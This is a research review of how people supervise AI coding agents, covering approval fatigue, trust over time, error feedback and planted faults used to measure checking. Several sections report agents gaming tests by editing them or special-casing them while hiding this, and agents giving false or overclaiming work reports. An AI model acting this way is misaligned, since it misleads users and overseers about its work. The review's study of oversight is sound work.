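Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could instead choose to approve all actions automatically, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

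People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Automatic approval removes a check, while an interruption suggests that somebody is watching. Anthropic thinks both become more common with experience because users change how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, an experienced user might interrupt the agent to correct an error that a new user would have stopped by refusing approval, and the higher interruption rate would not mean that experienced users catch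 more errors.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People interrupt only when they notice something, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of silent errors. For example, a user has no reason to stop an agent that totals half the rows in a file and reports the result as complete.

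The study's most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been readier to hand over control from the start. The study includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects growing trust, but it did not measure trust, and it notes that some users may have switched just because they disliked the default.

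People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still check the finished work just as much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Some developers may also review each action closely but not read all the code.

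### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how carefully people read permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

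Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught the command. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline explains few of the misses. Even if everyone had caught the command at the early rate, about 179 testers would have caught it and 874 would have missed it.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly, and that difference, rather than fatigue, would explain part of the decline.

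The artificial setting probably lowered the catch rate, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in a low catch rate, because the same article announced that an automated checker would replace manual approval by default for many customers. A rate as low as 13.6% still suggests that people often fail to read prompts, but the rate could be quite different for people working on their own projects.

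In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so it is impossible to tell from the approval rate alone whether people refuse the right prompts.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or more worth reading. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, because they can prefer another approach even when the plan would work.

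### Reviewing agents' code over several months

Code review provides better evidence of how the same people's checking changes over time. Agents can submit pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which a person usually reviews before the project accepts them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, so the agents are now old.

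Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the second half, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% approved less often. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

Approval of agents' pull requests in these projects rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

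Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But comments often point out problems, so better code would also get fewer comments. The researchers also found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which seems to count against a general improvement in the agents. However, each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate. Teams may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would have improved the code as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that the extra approvals would have been rational if the agents improved.

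### What developers say about their own checking

Interviews give some idea of what replaces close reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Many put effort into planning the work with the agent, but they rarely watched it as it ran. To review the result, they used four shortcuts:

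- They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning and its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit."

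Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material agents produce. The shortcuts catch errors that look strange, disrupt the plan or make a test fail, but they miss silent errors that the developer may never discover, such as a security flaw in code that passes its tests. The developers were experienced and mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents.

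Salerno and colleagues asked in 18 interviews and a survey how people's checking of agents had changed over time. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues also said that repeated success made further checking seem less valuable. These accounts cannot show whether the agents had been reliable or had only appeared so.

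### Trust ratings over repeated use

Most studies that repeatedly ask people about an LLM find that their opinions improve, though these studies usually involve chat or writing assistants. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked 302 people writing with an LLM, whose trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. The increase came mainly from people who started with low trust, so some of them may have been correcting excessive doubt. Low ratings also tend to rise when people answer the same question again, even if nothing has changed.

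Within a single session, people can come to trust agents more and check them less. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people often checked intermediate results early on but later accepted plausible ones as they tired or rushed to finish. Average trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. However, the first rating was about LLMs in general and the second was about a particular system, so the increase may partly reflect the different question.

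*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes closer to a test with known errors. Participants answered questions about videos over three rounds, using an AI assistant that was helpful at first but later deceptive. Over the rounds, more people went straight to the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video. When the assistant became deceptive, asking it and then checking the video became more common, rising from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Some people evidently noticed a problem, but most did not start checking. These figures measure reliance, so they do not show that the deceptive answers raised trust.

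People also react differently to the errors they do notice. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from LLMs. Of the respondents, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted LLMs slightly less and 31% said they trusted them much less. About half said they checked only some answers, often depending on what was at stake.

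Some participants seem to have lost trust only when they saw an example of a false answer in the survey. One had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it. This fits the weak form of the claim about unseen errors. Ryser and colleagues also conclude that misplaced trust can persist when users miss errors. But they surveyed people only once, so they could not observe how trust developed.

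### Four explanations for reduced checking

If missed errors make an agent look reliable, users may check less and then miss more. Developers say that apparent success makes them less watchful, but they also see plenty of failures. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Missed errors also poorly explain the decline in the dangerous-command test, because the researchers had not planted any earlier dangerous commands for the testers to miss. The usage studies cannot isolate the effect of missed errors because they do not compare people who missed errors with similar people who caught them.

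Agents have become much better, so some reduction in checking is justified. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and success rates rose. According to an earlier Anthropic study, success on the hardest tasks within the company doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

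However, these measures can miss the same errors that users miss. An LLM judged each session's success from the transcript, and under the stricter measure in the larger study, evidence of success included passing tests or the user saying that the work was good. A session with an error that neither the tests nor the user caught could therefore count as a success. Users also don't spend sessions fixing errors they haven't noticed, so debugging could decline because errors became rarer or because they became harder to notice.

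Better models are probably not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic found that this growth was smooth, without jumps after new model releases. It would expect such jumps if better models were the only cause.

People may stop reading because there is too much to read, whether or not they trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 agent users chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. Calculating the added risk would also require knowing how often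 people use automatic approval safely.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents do more than tire users. Agents produce more material than people can follow, so users fall back on quick approval. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to judge it. In the e × d model, fatigue mainly lowers the chance that a user checks a task, while skill loss lowers the chance that a check finds an error. Developers may then train agents on approvals from inattentive users, which would reward agents for work that is easy to approve.

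Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation or other uses of AI. That evidence makes a long-term loss of skill plausible, but the paper does not measure one in people who oversee agents. They also suggest tracking how often users disagree with an agent, since a decline could mean that users are becoming more acquiescent, though it could also mean that the agent has improved.

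Experienced users may stop approving every step because they have learned where to look. The rise in interruptions and the high rejection rate for plans both fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 76.6% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Checking less is not necessarily complacency, as Moray and Inagaki pointed out about older automation.

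Other evidence suggests that people do not always replace the checks they give up. Wu and colleagues examined whether developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions. Greater freedom was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it was not significantly associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, the kind of request a more selective reviewer should catch.

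### What data would separate the explanations

None of the usage data compares users' trust with the agent's true error rate. Claude Code's logs record approvals and interruptions, and the code-review data records approvals and comments, but neither includes a trust rating or an independent count of errors. Each explanation predicts something that researchers could observe if they had this information:

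| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unseen errors | With an unchanged agent, people who miss errors later check less than similar people who catch them |
| Real improvement | Independent graders find fewer errors, and checking falls roughly in step |
| Fatigue | Checking falls with the number of prompts, whatever the agent's record, and recovers after a break |
| A sensible shift | People approve more steps unread but catch at least as many serious errors |

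Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, fatigue might start the loop between trust and checking. A night's sleep would then not fully restore checking, because the user would also have come to believe the agent was more reliable. To detect this, researchers would need to record trust, checking and the agent's actual errors for the same people over several weeks, while keeping the agent unchanged.

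## Showing users the errors

If people trust an agent too much because they don't notice its errors, an obvious remedy is to make the errors visible. Designers can, for example, reveal the right answer afterward or have the agent report its own mistakes. This may change how much people trust the agent, how much they check its work, or how well they can tell good output from bad, but it does not always change all three. A user who learns that an agent gets one task in ten wrong may trust it less but still not know which tasks it got wrong.

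### Learning the right answer afterward

Outcome feedback tells the user the correct answer after the decision. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analyzing the data.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. The advisor was usually an LLM with instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's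 answer in that last conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, LLM advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. It also made it hardest for the advisor to change people's minds, because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Every switch was therefore a mistake. With feedback, people followed the advisor with a good record 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed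 the good advisor 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. They had expected people to begin warily and to defer only once the advisor had proved itself. But in Experiment 4, participants who disagreed with the LLM in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, before it had any track record. When participants got feedback, in Experiment 1, the share who gave in to the always-wrong advisor fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, in Experiment 2, reliance showed no systematic change.

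This supports the weak form of the claim about unseen errors, since people who never learned of the advisor's mistakes had no reason to lower their trust. It does not support the strong form, because participants without feedback did not come to rely on the advisor more over four conversations in which it was always wrong. However, five short conversations may be too few for such an effect to build up.

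Feedback can also increase reliance. In Experiment 3, people who had a good advisor and learned that it was right four times followed its wrong fifth answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people who had an equally good advisor but no feedback. With about 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The confirmed successes apparently raised people's trust and made them more likely to follow the advisor's first mistake. Outcome feedback therefore protects people only if errors happen early enough or often enough to show up in it.

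### Judging the advisor without judging the answer

Outcome feedback taught people something about how far to trust the advisor, but did little to help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, participants who had received feedback four times switched to 82% of the advisor's wrong answers and 76% of its right ones. Their accuracy on the question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

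People resisted false answers better when they were already confident. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback who disagreed with the LLM adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But people whose advisor had been wrong every time were no less likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude the advisor was unreliable. In the e × d model, every noticed error counts as a failure and lowers the user's estimate. If an unconfirmed suspicion does not count, the detection rate that matters for trust is lower than the share of errors users notice.

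Even people who distrusted the advisor often followed it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average but switched to its answer 61% of the time.

Participants in these conversations received advice rather than delegating work. They had already answered each question themselves and could inspect the advisor's argument. Someone who delegates a task to an agent may have no answer of their own to compare with the result. Participants had no financial stake in being accurate, and the LLMs argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to. An agent's accidental mistakes could be easier or harder to resist. The feedback was also immediate and authoritative, whereas news of an agent's mistake may arrive weeks later as a customer's complaint, or not at all.

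### Agents' reports of their own mistakes

Users could learn about errors sooner if agents reported them, and agents often have the information to do so. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents about their own runs on 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and remaining risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. An LLM could answer 52.0% of the questions from the agents' routine reports alone, and 92.7% from the full record.

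Even in 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the reports were enough to answer only 57.1% of the questions. In one run, an agent working on the web framework Django found that on some sites, someone who changed their password and then switched devices could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent's progress reports left this out, and the agent's user would have known to ask about it only if they already suspected the problem.

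Mentioning more events in reports would not be enough. Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of events that the reports had described too vaguely, and it made no measurable difference. Adding supporting evidence raised the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points more than a bare mention did. The readers were LLMs, so the experiment measures what information a report contains, and a busy person would probably take in less of it.

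Agents' reports can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real coding sessions. In 37.24% of them, the agent made at least one claim about its work that the session's records contradicted or did not support.

Yang and colleagues also studied cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error. In one, the agent reported a fix for missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent re-examined its code and found that it had been throwing away every database command. The admission helped explain the failure, but the user had already found it. The researchers chose these cases because they contained an admission, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents admit errors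 when challenged.

Agents do not always report problems that appear in their reasoning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The models could pass every test only by cheating, such as by editing the test or writing a special case for it. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts. Those three clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time, although they identified it in their reasoning 95% of the time.

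*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents doing review work left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

### Training models to confess

Developers can try to train models to disclose more. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats to get a higher reward for its answer can therefore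 get additional reward by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences with those word counts even though they were not the right lengths. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the average rate of missed confessions was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a miss as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing, so this appears to be a share of all responses, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If a model broke instructions in 20% of responses, a 4.4% miss rate would mean that it failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

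Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. Many silent errors are of this kind. For example, a confession would not have revealed that the agent totaled only half the revenue records. Confessions should work better for the cheating that Ozer and Nti observed, where the model's reasoning contained the information the user needed. OpenAI tested only the model, so the results don't show whether users would read confessions or check more because of them.

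### Whether admitting some errors hides others

If an agent admits some of its errors, users might be more likely to believe the ones it doesn't report. None of these studies tested that, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter.

Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and reports six of the errors. The other 94 tasks contain four errors, so a task without a reported error has about a 4% chance of being wrong, down from 10%. The user is right to trust these tasks more, but can relax too much. If the agent reported no errors and the user caught 40% of them, six would slip through. If the agent reports six and the user relaxes, catching only 10% of the remaining four, about 3.6 slip through, which is still fewer. But if the agent reports only three and the user relaxes just as much, 6.3 slip through, slightly more than if the agent had reported none.

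Admissions could also lower trust, because each one reveals a failure. In the cases that Yang and colleagues studied, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. But those users had caught the errors themselves, and people may react more kindly when an agent volunteers the error. Which effect is stronger probably also depends on the errors. If an agent admits trivial ones, its user may get used to seeing admissions that give little reason for concern.

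### Warnings that stop at the agent

Software can sometimes detect an error that the agent missed, but warning the agent is an unreliable way to tell the user about it.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies agents that get data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. An agent might ask how many samples in a catalog meet conditions A and B. If the agent gets one filter's name slightly wrong, the API may ignore that filter and return a plausible but inflated number. Of 15 public research APIs tested, 11 mishandled at least one plausible mistake without giving an error.

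The researchers' software checks a count by requesting related counts. The number of samples that meet both A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. Suppose 100 samples meet A, and the API ignores any condition about B. It then returns 100 for each of the first two counts. These add up to 200 instead of 100, so the software can detect that at least one count is wrong without having the correct answer.

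Dip and colleagues then compared ways of using the result. They gave seven models counting tasks with deliberate faults:

| Response to a suspicious count | Agent's final answer was wrong |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The software warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The software warns the agent, and the instructions allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7% |

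The warning alone made almost no difference to how often agents reported a wrong count. With an earlier version of the check, agents that received a warning still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of runs. The warning did affect how they presented it. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The other 60% would have given the user a wrong number with no sign that the system had flagged it. The Royal Majesty's autopilot likewise never read the GPS receiver's invalid-data flag.

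Allowing models to give no answer helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the count kept that share to about 4% or less for every model. It turns a silent error into a visible failure, so users learn that something went wrong without having to check.

The drawback is that the user often gets no answer. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, the system answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% for an unguarded agent. The system also cannot detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent. The experiment had no human users, so it did not test how people respond to missing answers. Some might take "cannot be determined" as a sign of a weak agent and switch to one that always produces a number.

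### Confidence ratings

The agents' stated confidence fell after a warning, but research on an older kind of aid suggests that showing it to users may not help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that recommended turning left or right and was correct about 87% of the time. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation. The ratings reflected how difficult the situation was, but seeing them did not lead people to use the advice better or steer more safely.

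Explaining the aid before the task looked more useful. In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students which factors the aid used, including the rule that a ship should normally pass behind the other. These students followed the aid more and steered better than participants in an earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to take this rule into account, so the explanation alone may not account for the difference.

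Participants in the earlier study had followed the aid only 71% of the time, less than its reliability warranted, so these experiments mainly concern people who trust an aid too little. Confidence ratings might be more useful to people who trust an agent too much, if the ratings are lower when the agent is wrong. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, confidence was low after separate software had found the fault. An agent that mistakes partial data for complete data may report high confidence, and showing that rating to users would add to their excessive trust.

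### Decisions the user did not ask for

An agent can follow its instructions correctly and still produce the wrong result for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes all the children live in the state and returns the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds nothing wrong, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. To catch the error, the teacher needed to know that the agent had made this assumption.

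The researchers tested whether showing such choices changes people's conclusions. They recruited 48 people with some knowledge of statistics and gave them two research questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Reasonable analyses of these questions can give anything from a negative to a positive result, depending on how the analyst handles the data. For one question, participants saw a single analysis with an extreme result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, along with the choices behind each.

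People who saw the alternatives gave the extreme result about 0.28 less weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent 138 seconds longer on the material and found it more demanding. Going from three analyses to nine had less effect than going from one to several. Participants rarely proposed a different analysis of their own when asked what they would do next, so simply urging them to check more might not have had the same effect.

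These results warrant caution because the display of several analyses always included the middle result, and it is unsurprising that people moved toward a number they could see. Every analysis was also defensible, so the experiment does not test whether the display helps people recognize a wrong one.

Other designs show an agent's decisions while it works or after it finishes. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side panel called Sidecar for the few minutes people spend waiting for an agent. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, but many found its log unreadable, and one who could not evaluate what it was doing said, "I basically trust it." Sidecar picks out the decisions the agent made without instructions. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice things they had forgotten to specify,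 which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. Their mental workload also went up, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to the main task.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for research runs that last hours. It shows a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and links each decision to its results. In a comparison with an ordinary chat window and file list, 14 researchers reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took less effort. Atlas may have reduced effort because it saved people from searching a very long transcript, whereas Sidecar gave them something extra to read.

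People may still miss errors even when they can see the agent's decisions more clearly. In the web-agent study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers partly because the display contained evidence. One participant explained that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." But a decision the agent made without asking would affect the criteria this participant could not think of. A display of the agent's decisions could help by naming those criteria, but researchers would have to plant errors in the agent's work to test this.

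### When a visible error costs too much trust

Showing people errors can also make them trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie their payment to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

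Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues shows a similar contrast. LLM advisors that had been right only half the time persuaded people in 55% of final conversations, compared with 90% for those that had always been right. For human advisors, the gap was much smaller, at 45% compared with 51%. Even so, an LLM with a mixed record was still about as persuasive as a human with a perfect one. Most of the drop in the LLMs' persuasiveness was also deserved, because an advisor that is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than chance.

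A fall in trust is an overcorrection only if trust ends up lower than the system's reliability warrants. The ship experiments come closer to showing this. In the earlier study that Pharmer and colleagues describe, people rejected the aid's advice more often than it was wrong, and when they rejected it, the ships passed less than half as far apart as when they accepted it. Users of an LLM agent might overcorrect by redoing good work by hand or abandoning a useful agent after one embarrassing mistake.

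Guo and Yang's model, which gives failures extra weight, also predicts too little trust when users see every failure. Reporting errors alongside the number of tasks that someone has verified as correct might help, since three errors in 10 tasks is a much higher error rate than three in 300. It might not be enough, because participants in the forecasting studies had seen the algorithm's successes too.

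Explaining why an automated aid might err can restore users' trust, but not necessarily to the right level. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

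This is a particular risk with LLM agents, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any failure. The explanation may be wrong. Yang and colleagues found four kinds of false or unsupported claim in agents' reports, including faulty technical explanations. A user who asks why a task failed could receive an invented reason, find it convincing and go back to accepting the agent's work.

Even a true explanation of an error improves calibration only if it helps the user predict the next one. For example, a user who learns that a tool returns at most 1,000 rows knows to check results from large files and can worry less about small ones. A user who learns only that the agent misread a file may feel reassured, but still won't know which later results to check.

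## Planting known faults to measure and restore checking

Designers can show users an error only after a person or software has found it. A planted fault avoids this problem, because whoever inserted it knows where it is and can see whether the user notices.

During the Cold War, the US air-defense system SAGE added artificial aircraft to radar screens to keep operators alert through long, uneventful shifts. In 1970, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg similarly suggested hiding bugs in programs, because programmers who knew the bugs were there would have less reason to be overconfident. Soon afterward, Harlan Mills of IBM used hidden bugs to estimate how many real ones a program still contained.

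It is hard to measure people's checking and improve it at the same time. If planted faults make people more careful, the measured detection rate no longer describes their usual work. A company that wants to know the usual rate should plant few faults and wait to share the results. To raise the rate, it should plant more and promptly tell people what they missed.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

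Pfleeger (1998) explains Mills's method in *Software Quality*. One member of a test team inserts S known faults into a program. The other testers find s of these, along with n real faults. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the share of planted faults they find (s/S) equals the share of real faults (n/N), where N is the total number of real faults. Rearranging gives N = S × n/s.

The share s/S estimates d, the detection rate. In the earlier 100-task example, the agent made ten errors and the user noticed two. Suppose somebody plants 20 faults in similar work and the user catches four. The estimated detection rate is 20%, and the estimated number of real errors is 2/0.2 = 10, which is correct.

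However, 20 planted faults are too few for a precise estimate. With four of the 20 found, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 6% to 44%. Dividing two by each limit gives a range of about five to 35 real errors in 100 tasks, so the agent's reliability could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate proper confidence limits for Mills's estimate.

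Planting 200 faults and finding 40 would narrow the interval to about 15% to 26%, but few users would put up with so many. The uncertainty from having found only two real errors would also remain. Even if the detection rate were known to be exactly 20%, a user facing 20 real errors would notice two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

A company could pool results from many users to get a good average, but that average might not suit any particular user. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for instance, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners.

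Planted faults are also useful when a tester finds no real errors. If a tester finds all ten planted faults and no real ones, Pfleeger's formula gives 10/11, or 91%, confidence that the program has no faults. If the program did contain one real fault, as easy to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the tester would find all ten planted faults before it only one time in 11. For 98% confidence, the tester would have to find 49 planted faults and no real ones. The chance that the program has no faults also depends on how likely a fault was before the test, so these percentages are not quite that chance, although Pfleeger describes them that way.

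### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mills's estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted faults are as easy to catch as real ones. If the user in the example caught 40% of the planted faults but only 20% of the real errors, the estimate would be 2/0.4 = 5, half the true number. Planting more faults would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Pfleeger points out that testers don't know a program's typical faults until they have found them. One solution is to copy faults from similar past projects, which for an agent could mean reusing its past mistakes. But a record of past mistakes contains only those somebody caught, so the copies would probably be easier to find than the errors still hidden.

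Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) compared real software faults with two artificial kinds. Faults that a program generated by making small changes to the code were similar to real ones, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. If so, hand-planted faults would make the estimate of remaining errors too high. However, the comparison concerned software testing, and people reading an agent's report might find different faults hard to detect.

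Planted faults that make small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", are realistic if most faulty programs are almost correct. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls this assumption the competent programmer hypothesis. It fits some agent errors, but others are omissions. If an agent totals only half the rows in a file, the user has no altered figure to spot. The chapter calls the assumptions behind estimates of remaining faults "troubling", but says a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess.

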